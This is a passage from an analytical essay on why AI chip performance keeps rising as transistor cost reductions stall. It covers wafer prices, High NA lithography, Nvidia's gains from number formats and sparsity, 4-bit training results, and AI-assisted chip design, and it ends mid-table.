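For the phone chip, the higher wafer price cancels the gain in density almost exactly. In general, a denser process makes transistors cheaper only if the wafer price rises by less than the density, after allowing for any change in yield. Doubling the defects adds 9% to the cost of the phone chip's transistors but doubles the cost of the AI chip's. This is one reason designers of very large chips usually wait for a process to mature before using it.

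The comparison also depends on the uncertain price of N3. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a lower figure of about $20,000. At that price, moving the phone chip to N2 would make each transistor 28% more expensive. The reported 10 to 20% rise to $30,000 fits the higher N3 price much better, so the cost per transistor would more likely stay roughly flat.

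TechNode reported in June 2025 that an A14 wafer might cost up to $45,000. TSMC expects typical chips on A14 to be 1.2 times as dense as on N2, so at that price each transistor would cost 25% more than on N2. For transistors to cost no more than on N2, an A14 wafer would have to cost $36,000 or less.

### Whether cost per transistor has been flat since 28 nm

Google's Milind Shah told a chip conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor, which used to fall by 30% with each generation, had stayed flat since 28 nm. That node entered production in 2011. Or-Bach, who runs a company developing 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking, had made the same claim in 2014 and took Shah's statement as confirmation. According to PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago*, transistors cost slightly more at 5 nm and 3 nm than at 28 nm in Google's figures.

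Other estimates show a slowdown instead of a halt. Live in the Future, a little-known website, calculated the cost per billion transistors from estimated wafer prices and published transistor densities. The cost fell 18% a year from $11.30 at 90 nm to $2.77 at 28 nm, then 9% a year to $0.97 at 3 nm, before rising to $1.18 at 2 nm.

Much of the disagreement comes from which density figure is used. Published figures usually describe tightly packed logic, while real chips also contain memory and input-output circuits, which have shrunk less. The website gives TSMC's 5 nm process 171 million transistors per square millimetre, but the H100, made on a process of that class, has 98 million. Nvidia's GK110, a large 28 nm graphics processor from 2012, had about 12.6 million. At the website's wafer prices of $3,000 for 28 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm, and ignoring yield, a billion transistors cost $3.36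 on the GK110 and $2.30 on the H100. The cost still fell by about a third in ten years, before inflation, but far more slowly than it used to.

The estimates are also less independent than they look. In a talk reported by Cadence, which makes chip-design software, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM traced all the charts of rising transistor costs to a single report by the consultancy IBS. The report relied on a model because manufacturers keep their costs secret. Intel said at the time that its costs were still falling. The website's wafer prices also come partly from IBS.

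Two later models both show 2 nm breaking the trend but differ on what follows. SemiWiki describes a 2024 forecast from the research firm TechInsights in which logic transistors become more expensive at 2 nm and again at the first CFET node, because the shrink is small or the process is new, but keep getting modestly cheaper at other nodes. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, is more pessimistic. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 on N5 and $11 on A16, although anything from the high single digits to the low teens is plausible for A16. The model is proprietary, and as the table shows, doubling the defect density would be enough to cause a jump of that size. If defects do explain some of the increase, that part would disappear as yields improved.

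### Factories, machines and designs

Bajarin estimates that factory capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Spread over five years of full production, that cost rises from about $5,300 to $9,700 per wafer, before materials, power or wages. The increase is partly because manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. They kept 60 to 70% of it at the last major transition, but gate-all-around transistors and backside power need many new machines.

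The most expensive chipmaking machines are the ones that print the patterns. heise online's *Lithography systems* puts the price of an ordinary EUV machine at €170 to €200 million and that of a High NA machine, which prints finer lines, at about €350 million. ASML's *Financial performance* shows that the company recorded sales of four High NA machines in 2025, two more than in 2024, and that revenue from them rose by €0.7 billion, which is consistent with a price of about €350 million each. ASML also sold 44 ordinary EUV machines in 2025.

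Design costs are harder to establish. The most widely quoted figure for a 2 nm chip is $725 million, another IBS estimate. TechNode gives the same number as the cost of taking TSMC's 2 nm process from research to mass production. That would be implausibly low, since ASML alone spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, so the figure probably refers to designing a chip. It is a modelled cost for a complex chip designed largely from scratch, and a company that reuses earlier work would pay less.

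Whatever the exact design cost, whether a company can afford it depends on how many chips it makes. A $725 million design adds about $7 to each of 100 million phone chips, $145 to each of 5 million AI chips, and $7,250 to each of 100,000 specialised chips. The specialised chips would have to be extraordinarily valuable to justify using the newest process.

### Why TSMC and Intel differ on High NA

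Intel already uses High NA EUV machines in production, while TSMC will wait until 2030. In April 2026, TSMC's Kevin Zhang called the machines "very, very expensive", according to The Edge Singapore. TrendForce's *TSMC Rejects High-NA EUV Investment Concerns, Confirms Purchase for R&D Use* (2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, told shareholders in June that the company had bought some for research and wasn't using them in production only because of their cost.

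Two or three ordinary EUV exposures can replace one High NA exposure. ASML rates its current machines at about 220 wafers an hour for ordinary EUV and 175 for High NA. If a machine runs 80% of the time for five years, its purchase price is about €24 per exposure for ordinary EUV and €57 for High NA. The ratio is close to the 2.5 given in Futurum's *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026). By purchase price alone, one High NA exposure costs more than two ordinary ones and less than three. Including the extra etching and the defects from repeated exposures would shift the comparison further in favour of High NA.

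Intel's ordinary-EUV fallback for 14A needs three exposures on the affected layers, according to Tom's Hardware, so High NA should pay for itself there. The fallback follows the same design rules, so customers wouldn't have to change their designs if High NA disappointed. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, still expects a 14A wafer to cost more than an 18A one, partly because of High NA, Tom's Hardware reported.

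TSMC faces a different choice because it already owns so many ordinary EUV machines. It had 56% of all installed EUV machines in 2023, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026). Even a third exposure on a machine TSMC has already paid for can be cheaper than buying a High-NA machine.

Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, doubts that cost is the real reason. He points out that two ordinary machines cost about as much as one High NA machine, and that DRAM makers, who watch costs more closely than anyone, are adopting High NA. He thinks TSMC's customers object to printing large AI chips in two joined halves. Intel's first High NA product is a laptop processor, which doesn't have to be printed that way.

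Later events suggest that Hutcheson is only partly right. In September, TSMC (2026) and ASML announced a plan for larger masks that would remove the need for joining, but these won't reach production until 2033. TSMC intends to start using High NA with today's masks in 2030. Wei said on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that the technology would be mature and cheap enough for volume production by then. Both companies' decisions therefore make sense on cost, given the machines they own and the chips they make.

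### Fewer manufacturers and more research

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made logic chips on the most advanced process of the day. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still do. GlobalFoundries, then one of the largest contract manufacturers, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 because it didn't expect enough business to justify the investment. TSMC was already making 7 nm chips, so such chips were physically possible. Japan's Rapidus is trying to join the three, but it has delayed full-scale production to 2028.

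Intel nearly followed GlobalFoundries in abandoning leading-edge processes. In 2025 it said it needed commitments from outside customers to continue developing them, according to Bits&Chips. It did not commit to producing its 14A process until July 2026, when demand for its own processors was strong.

Research has also become more expensive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing the research spending of chip and equipment companies by the wages of skilled workers. By this measure, keeping transistor density doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year over that period.

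Under TSMC's current plans, density grows by about 7% a year instead of the 35% needed to double every two years. Even if research effort had stayed at its 2014 level, output per researcher would now be about a ninetieth of what it was in the early 1970s. Effort has probably grown, since ASML's research spending alone rose 9% in 2025.

The measure exaggerates the decline in some ways. Researchers now spend much of their time on power, packaging and yield, which density doesn't capture. The measure also counts every doubling equally, although a doubling today adds billions of transistors to a chip and one in 1971 added a few thousand. But forecasts of steady exponential growth depend on steady doublings, which have become much more expensive.

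### Whether AI can pay for the next nodes

Rising costs need not stop progress if buyers value the result enough. Bajarin argues that AI companies now judge chips by how much work they do per watt and how much revenue a data centre can earn, rather than by cost per transistor. He thinks the industry might have paused or slowed drastically without AI.

A more expensive process can pay for itself in a data-centre chip. The silicon in an H100 costs about $570, or 2% of the chip's $30,000 price, according to the yield formula with a $16,000 wafer and no allowance for spare parts. If a new process doubled this cost and cut power by 30%, the chip would cost $570 more but save about $900 of electricity over five years. The saving is worth far more where the power supply limits the size of a data centre, because the same supply could then support 43% more computation. A phone maker would find it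 much harder to absorb a doubling in the cost of a $45 chip.

TSMC's customers have changed quickly, as its revenue shows. The table combines figures from Fintool, TSMC (2026) and 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. High-performance computing includes processors for servers and personal computers as well as AI chips.

| Quarter | High-performance computing (share of revenue) | Smartphones (share of revenue) | N2 (share of wafer revenue) |
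|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 57% | 30% | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 68% | 21% | 8% |

Total revenue grew by 51% over the year, so revenue from high-performance computing rose by about 80% and from smartphones by only about 6%. TSMC has responded by building more factories. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the company would invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, more than the $53.6 billion analysts had expected. TSMC has about 20 factories under way, compared with the usual four or five.

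Customers are also accepting higher prices. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, reports that TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10% more for advanced processes in 2027, and a further 10 to 15% for extra high-performance computing capacity. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) adds that some customers may have to pay in advance. These increases apply to existing processes, so buyers pay more per transistor for the same technology. They reflect scarce capacity and TSMC's market power. The company's operating margin rose from 50.6% to 58.7% in a year.

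TSMC can currently afford more research with ease. Its profit in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$763 billion (about $24 billion), more than six times its operating expenses, which include all of its research spending. ASML's manufacturing capacity is a tighter constraint. ASML had already planned to expand capacity by 30% in 2027, but customers have repeatedly raised their forecasts of how many machines they need (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

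Much of TSMC's investment, however, goes into adding capacity for an existing process. The company used to stop expanding a process once capacity reached its target, but it is now building several new factories for N3, which dates from 2022. Nvidia's Rubin processors use N3, while Apple was among the first to reserve N2. AI revenue has given TSMC enough money to develop new processes, but phone chips still help to pay for a new process in its first years.

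A16's backside power mainly benefits AI processors. A16 will therefore be a better test of whether AI companies will buy enough wafers to make a process profitable when the phone market has little use for it. Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14* reports that most customers will skip A16. A14 will probably have broader support. Wei said in October that more customers were involved in A14 than in N2 at the same stage, and that he expected A14 to become the larger node.

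Relying on one market is risky, since factories take years to build and AI spending could fall in the meantime. Investors were already worried in October about returns on that spending, and the shares and bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell sharply in one week that month. A slump would leave TSMC with expensive factories to pay for and less reason to develop its next process quickly.

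### Colwell's prediction

Robert Colwell, who led the design of Intel's Pentium Pro processor, predicted in 2013 that economics would end Moore's law before physics did. He expected this to happen in 2020 at the earliest, or possibly 2022, with 7 nm or 5 nm as the last node. TSMC has since introduced the denser N3 and N2 nodes, so density kept improving for longer than he expected. His prediction was closer on cost per transistor, which several of the estimates above show had nearly stopped falling by the dates he named.

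According to The Register's *Silicon daddy*, he based his reasoning on how Intel made money. Intel sold about three million Pentium Pros at roughly $1,000 each over a year and a half, and its managers considered that a modest business. The real profits came from shrinking the same design onto later processes and selling it cheaply in huge numbers. A company that expected no profitable 5 nm process would therefore have less reason to pay for a flagship chip at 7 nm, so investment could stop a generation early.

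Because of AI, the most expensive products now pay for development directly, which reverses the part of this argument about flagships. The Pentium Pro brought in about $3 billion over eighteen months, while TSMC earned about $32 billion from high-performance computing in the third quarter of 2026, counting only what it charged to make the chips. TSMC can also keep selling an older process for years, as it is doing with N3, so it can recover its investment even if the next process is late. That makes a sudden collapse in investment less likely than Colwell feared, but it also lets TSMC wait longer between nodes.

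## What chip design, number formats and stacking can still add

Longer waits between new manufacturing processes matter less if AI chips can improve without them. From Nvidia's K20X in 2012 to its H100 in 2022, the peak speed of a single chip rose about 1,000-fold, from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, credits better manufacturing processes with only a 2.5-fold gain.

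### Where the thousandfold gain came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally divided the gain into four factors. In a later talk, published as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he extended the account to Blackwell, the generation after the H100. He gave no new factor for complex instructions, so the table's value for them is 5,000 divided by the other factors.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
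|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The factors multiply to the right total, but that total compares 32-bit operations on the K20X with 8-bit operations on the H100, half of which are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The H100 also draws 700 watts, compared with 235 for the K20X, so operations per joule rose only about 340-fold.

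Dally measures the contribution of the process by performance per watt. Counting transistors gives it a much larger share. The K20X has about 7 billion transistors, runs at 732 megahertz and performs 2,688 multiply-adds per cycle. The H100 has 80 billion, runs at 1.83 gigahertz and performs about 541,000. The thousandfold gain then splits as follows:

- 11 from more transistors
- 2.5 from a faster clock
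- 18 from more multiply-adds per transistor in each cycle
- 2 from sparsity

By this count, more and faster transistors contributed a factor of about 28, partly because the H100 is a larger chip, and design contributed a factor of about 36. The two accounts differ because power limits how many transistors a chip can use. Without shorter formats and complex instructions, Nvidia would have had to leave most of the H100's extra transistors switched off, but it also needed those transistors to build half a million multiply-add circuits. By either account, design contributed more than half of the gain, but much of its contribution depended on denser chips.

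### Which of these gains can repeat

Making instructions more complex would now save little energy. On a 45 nm process, a graphics processor uses about 30 picojoules (pJ) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 pJ, so when an instruction performs just one, nearly all the energy is overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices, which performs 64 multiply-adds for 110 pJ of arithmetic and the same 30 pJ of overhead. The energy per multiply-add fell from 31.5 to 2.2 pJ, or 14-fold, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. He puts the overhead in current chips at about 11%, so removing all of it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

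This overhead also means that the factors in Dally's table aren't independent. A 32-bit multiply-add takes 4.6 pJ on the same process. With 30 pJ of overhead on each, switching to 16 bits would have saved only 9% of the energy. Shorter formats saved a larger share once one instruction did many operations.

Sparsity might provide one more doubling. Nvidia's version requires two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. Developers set the smallest weights to zero and retrain the model to compensate, and the chip then stores and multiplies only the remaining weights. Dally suggests removing more weights in future, but irregular patterns are hard to exploit and a stricter pattern leaves the model less freedom. So far, sparsity has mainly helped with running models. On Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, it raises the peak rate by a factor of 1.4, and Nvidia quotes Rubin's training speeds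 without it.

Rubin also shows how much recent progress depends on number formats. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications and the transistor count from Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Its figures exclude sparsity.

| | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (billions) | 80 | 336 | 4.2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8.8 |
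| 4-bit operations per second | – | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 (against 8-bit on the H100) |

At 16 bits, Rubin does no more work per transistor than the H100. All of the gain not explained by its additional transistors comes from using shorter number formats and devoting more of the chip to them.

Energy efficiency follows the same pattern. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin processors in a 100-megawatt data centre, which gives 1.6 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. A server with eight H100s draws 11.3 kilowatts and performs 0.7 × 10¹² per joule. The gain is about 2.3 times in four years, slightly understated because the Rubin figure includes power for the whole site and the H100 figure only for the server. With the shortest number format each chip supports, the gain is tenfold.

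Some advertised gains are smaller than they look. Tom's Hardware reports a fivefold advantage for Rubin over Blackwell in running models, but this compares Rubin with sparsity to Blackwell without it. With sparsity on both, the advantage is about 2.5-fold.

### Why shorter numbers save energy

A multiplier circuit multiplies every bit of one binary number by every bit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication by hand. Its size and energy use therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. Dally's figures for whole numbers fit this closely. On a 45 nm process, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one takes 0.2 pJ, about a sixteenth as much.

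A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies only the significands and adds the exponents.

| Format | Bits in the significand | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 576 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 11 | 121 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 4 | 16 |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 4 |

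The multiplier shrinks 144-fold from 32 bits to 4, but the resources needed to move data and add up results fall more slowly. This is why Dally's factor for number formats only doubles from the H100 to Blackwell, although the multiplier shrinks fourfold.

A 4-bit number in Nvidia's NVFP4 format can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6, so each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the scale is 0.02, so 0.12 is stored as 6. A value of 0.033 becomes 1.65, which rounds to 1.5 and decodes as 0.030. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. A large number can make small numbers in its block round to zero, and shorter blocks limit how many are affected. The scale adds half a bit per number, so each number takes 4.5 bits.

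For running a language model, the reduction in memory traffic matters as much as the simpler arithmetic. Llama 3 70B's weights shrink from 140 gigabytes to 39 in this format. Two H100s could read them in about 6 milliseconds instead of 21, which would raise the maximum speed for a single user from 48 tokens per second to about 170.

*Compression Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that models with 4-bit weights lose almost no accuracy. It also finds that going from 4 bits to 1 only halves a model's size, approximately, at the same quality, because a 1-bit model needs about twice as many weights. Researchers still disagree about the best number of bits per weight. *ParetoQ* (2025) describes earlier work that favoured 4 to 6 bits and other work that favoured 1.58 bits, the amount of information in a weight that can only be −1, 0 or 1. It attributes much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers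 trained their models and rounded the weights.

### Training at four bits

Training is harder to do in low precision because it adds up many small corrections, and systematic rounding errors accumulate. Engineers reduce these errors with stochastic rounding. A value of 1.3 lies between the representable values 1 and 1.5, so the chip rounds it up 60% of the time and down 40%, which gives the right average. Engineers also mix the numbers in a block together before rounding, so that no single large number sets the scale for the whole block.

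*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes Nvidia's largest published test of 4-bit training, in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several methods and tested them on two other models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares six 4-bit methods on a shorter run. The table gives the increase in loss (how badly a model predicts text) at the end of training.

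| Experiment | Parameters | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | slightly over 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, about 3 billion active | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit | 0.87–2.88% |

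The differences in loss between Nvidia's 4-bit and 8-bit models had little effect on most tests. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit model scored 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored about three points lower on coding, which Nvidia thinks may be noise.

None of these models trained entirely at 4 bits. Linear layers do most of the arithmetic, and Nvidia kept 16% of those in the 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues ran every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. Short experiments can miss such failures. The ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first.

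The layers left at 16 bits cost a lot of time. On Nvidia's GB200, 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic runs half as fast. If all linear layers need equal work, Nvidia's mixture takes

0.84 / 2 + 0.16 × 2 = 0.74

times as long as 8-bit training, a speed-up of 1.35 instead of 2. Keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits would raise it to 1.7.

In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so making up the 1.5% gap in loss would take about 35% more compute, which would cancel the whole 1.35-fold gain. This estimate is pessimistic, because Nvidia found that it could close much of the gap by switching to 16 bits near the end of training, and its later GB300 runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, but doubling the advertised speed clearly does not double the amount of useful training.

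Predictions for larger models conflict. *QuEST* (2025) fits a scaling law in which 4 bits become the best choice for a 14-gigabyte model at about 30 training tokens per parameter, and at fewer tokens per parameter for larger models. *Quartet* (2025) makes a similar case for native 4-bit training. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) instead finds that the best precision rises with compute but stays between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), finds that a model can keep improving at low precision as compute grows, but its error may fall more slowly. If that holds for language models, the penalty for using 4 bits would be greatest in the largest training runs, where the savings matter most.

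The halving of number widths has to end soon in any case. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has one bit. If each number also needs half a bit for its share of the scale factor, going from 4 bits to 2 would reduce memory traffic by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. *Compression Scaling Laws* concludes that going below 4 bits isn't worthwhile if speed rises only in proportion to the bits saved, as on current hardware. Two bits would still help if speed rose with the square of that saving. Dally expects formats well below 4 bits and points out that compression can store a number in less than one bit on average. That saves memory, but the chip still has to decode the number before multiplying it.

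If number formats and sparsity each provided one more doubling and chips eliminated their remaining instruction overhead, the combined gain would be a factor of about 4.5. The same three sources gave a factor of 400 between the K20X and the H100.

Running circuits more slowly, at a lower voltage, can also save energy. Dally's group built a tiny 4-bit test chip on a 5 nm process that performed 95.6 trillion operations per joule at 0.46 volts, with half of its inputs zero. That is about ten times as many as the B200, which uses a similar process. But the test chip's clock ranges from 152 to 1,760 megahertz, and it presumably runs slowest at its lowest voltage. A large AI chip that ran this way would need many times as much silicon to do the same work. The test chip also has no external memory or network to power.

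### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much specialised chips, or accelerators, would improve once transistors stopped improving. To answer this, they separated a chip's physical resources from the quality of its design.

They collected data sheets for 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 graphics processors, and built a model of what a chip's physical properties alone should allow. The model estimates the number of transistors as

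4.99 × 10⁹ × (area / node²)^0.877

with the area in square millimetres and the node name in nanometres. Node names measure nothing, so the formula works only as a fit to past chips. For a chip of the H100's size at 5 nm, it predicts 106 billion transistors, a third more than the real number. The model then limits how many transistors can run at once within the chip's power budget, and adjusts for their speed and energy use.

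Fuchs and Wentzlaff divided each chip's actual improvement by its predicted physical improvement, and called the result the chip specialisation return. If a chip is ten times as fast as an older one and its physical resources explain a factor of five, the return is 2. They applied this to four fields:

- Bitcoin mining chips improved 510-fold in speed per unit of area. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves 1.7 for design.
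- Video decoders became up to 64 times as fast, but the return for the fastest was below 1, because they had about 36 times as many transistors and used them less well.
- Graphics processors drew video games four to six times as fast after six years. The return stayed between about 0.95 and 1.4.
- Neural networks for image recognition ran up to 24 times as fast on reprogrammable chips, with returns of up to 6.

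The last field was new, and researchers were still finding better algorithms. In the others, the first move to a specialised chip brought a large gain, and later gains were small. Fuchs and Wentzlaff wrote in a summary for Computer Architecture Today that "optimization gains are non-recurring."

To project the limits, they plotted each chip's actual performance against its physical potential and kept the Pareto frontier, the chips that no other chip beat on both counts. They fitted two curves to it. In one, performance grows linearly with physical potential. In the other, it grows logarithmically, so each doubling of potential adds the same amount of performance. Extending both curves to the best chip that a 5 nm process would allow gave a high and a low estimate. They chose 5 nm because it was the final node projected in an industry roadmap at the time.

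| Field | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | 3–130 | 1.2–14 |
| Graphics | 1.4–2.5 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Neural networks on reprogrammable chips | 2.1–3.4 | 2.7–3.5 |
| Bitcoin mining | 2–20 | 1.4–5 |

The range for video decoding is too wide to be much use as a forecast, because the curves separate quickly beyond the data. Bitcoin mining is a better test. The curves predicted 24 to 82 billion hashes (the calculation miners repeat) per joule at 5 nm. Bitmain's Antminer S19 XP, a 5 nm machine from 2022, achieves about 47 billion, near the middle of that range. Progress continued after 5 nm, which wasn't the last node.

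AI chips were an exception to this pattern for a while. The gain from the K20X to the H100, divided by the gain in transistors and clock speed, is the factor of 36 calculated above, far more than in any of the mature fields. Much of what looked like better hardware came from developers choosing easier calculations and designers building chips for them. AI developers could accept 8-bit arithmetic and choose models built from large matrix multiplications, whereas Bitcoin chip designers can't change the calculation because every hash must be exactly right. Developers may find other ways to make the work easier, but they can shorten the numbers only a few more times.

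### Could a 12 nm chip beat newer ones?

*Defying Moore*, a study in Communications of the ACM, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about design. It uses 12 nm as a starting point partly because US export controls restrict China's access to newer processes. It first asks how much newer processes help AI chips, and divides a program's running time into shares limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays. If a new process speeds these up by factors s_c, s_b and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

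1 / (r_c/s_c + r_b/s_b + r_l/s_l)

where r_c, r_b and r_l are the shares of time. For a language model, the study takes 64% for arithmetic, 26% for bandwidth and 10% for delays. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and leaves bandwidth unchanged, because memory stacks can connect to old processes as well as new ones. The whole program then runs only 2.9 times as fast. The gain from 7 nm to 3 nm is 1.45-fold.

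These results depend heavily on the assumed memory bandwidth. Once arithmetic is very fast, the program spends most of its time waiting for data. If both the 12 nm and 3 nm chips had twice the bandwidth, the same formula would give a gain of about 4.1 instead of 2.9. The small gain is therefore due as much to the imbalance between arithmetic and memory as to the process. A designer with 3 nm transistors would also buy faster memory, as Nvidia has done.

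The study then models a specialised 12 nm design called Galileo, which leaves out circuits that AI doesn't need and sends data directly between parts of the chip to keep its arithmetic units busier. One version trains models 2.2 times as fast as Nvidia's 7 nm A100, with six times the energy efficiency and a smaller chip. A larger version trains models only 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 and runs them 1.4 times as fast, with three to four times the efficiency.

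The comparison favours Galileo because Galileo is only a simulation, while the Nvidia chips are real products running real software, and because the H100 used is a 350-watt version with about three quarters of the peak speed of the 700-watt one. Galileo still loses to the H100 in training BERT, an early language model, because the H100 uses 8-bit arithmetic. Galileo could use 8 bits too, as the study rightly notes, but Nvidia could also reduce Galileo's advantages by adopting a better data layout.

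If the simulations are right, Nvidia's chips were noticeably worse than the best designs their processes allowed. Newer processes would still help, since Galileo would be up to 2.9 times faster at 3 nm, according to the study's own model.

### More silicon and better silicon

Blackwell and Rubin each consist of two dies of nearly the maximum printable size, joined so closely that software can use them as one processor. Dally admitted that with this step, "we kind of cheated a little bit". Two dies do twice as much work as one, but they also use twice the silicon and, at the same speed, twice the power. Nvidia's 2025 plan for Rubin Ultra doubled the number of dies to four and the 4-bit speed from 50 × 10¹⁵ to 100 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Performance per package would double without any improvement in the dies themselves.

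Splitting a processor into smaller dies, called chiplets, can make silicon cheaper. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of dies of 800 square millimetres work, compared with 82% of dies a quarter of that size. If a manufacturer tests the small dies first and packages only the good ones, it needs 45% less silicon for each working processor. It can also make the memory and input-output circuits on an older, cheaper process. Packaging costs offset some of the saving, and carrying signals between dies takes extra circuits and energy. Chips with spare circuits, such as the H100, gain less because they can already tolerate defects. Nvidia uses full-sized dies in its packages, which gives customers more silicon but saves little on yield.

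In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) estimate what it would take to continue past gains by using more silicon. Over the next eight nodes, from 3 nm to A1.8, an accelerator's area would have to grow at least 78-fold and its manufacturing cost 117-fold. An 800-square-millimetre chip would grow to cover nearly nine tenths of a wafer. The estimate assumes that current design methods continue. Because it measures what matching past gains would require, it is best read as evidence that the old pace will not last.

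Stacking dies can save energy as well as space. Folding a circuit into two layers halves its footprint, which makes wires that cross the whole circuit about 30% shorter. Memory offers a larger potential saving. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, reading a 32-bit word from a small memory next to the arithmetic takes about 5 pJ. Reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50 pJ, of which 45 pJ goes to moving the address and the data. A layer of memory directly above the arithmetic could avoid much of that. Where stacking doesn't shorten the paths data takes, it only adds more silicon and more heat to remove. Yu and Wentzlaff find that liquid cooling could keep a limited number of layers fully active.

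### Designing chips with AI

AI can also help design chips. At Google, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a system to place large blocks, such as memories, on a chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* reports that the system took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google has used the system for several generations of its AI chips. In 2024, the company reported that wiring was 6.2% shorter than in the experts' layouts for the blocks the system placed in the most recent generation.

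Other researchers disputed the method's advantage. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better. Igor Markov, who wrote the 2014 review of computing limits, also criticised Google's comparisons and the lack of complete data. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team hadn't trained the system on other chips beforehand, had used far less computing power, and had tested it on outdated designs. These are serious differences. Google's use of the layouts in real products shows that they work, but not that they beat the best alternative, because its published figures compare them with human experts and not with the latest commercial tools.

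Nvidia has applied AI to smaller circuits. Its researchers reported in 2022 that PrefixRL had designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than a commercial tool's version with the same delay. The H100 generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

Such gains bring designs closer to the frontier of an existing process without changing what its transistors and wires can do. They are also modest for a whole chip. If wires use half the switching energy, making all of them 6.2% shorter saves about 3%, compared with 25 to 30% for TSMC's next full node.

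AI could have a larger effect by making design cheaper. Dally estimates that designing a new graphics processor takes 3,000 person-years. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, that is $750 million, close to the IBS estimate for a 2 nm chip. If AI cut the work to a tenth, specialised chips that would sell too few units to cover such a cost could become profitable. Each would still face the limit that Fuchs and Wentzlaff describe, in which the first good design brings a large gain and later designs bring much smaller ones.

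## Technologies outside the claim

Better design only brings chips closer to the limits of ordinary CMOS. A technology that worked differently could exceed those limits without refuting Cannell's claim, which excludes exotic hardware. The table lists four technologies that each violate at least one of the assumptions Ho and colleagues used to define CMOS.

| Technology | Assumption dropped | Possible gain | Main cost |
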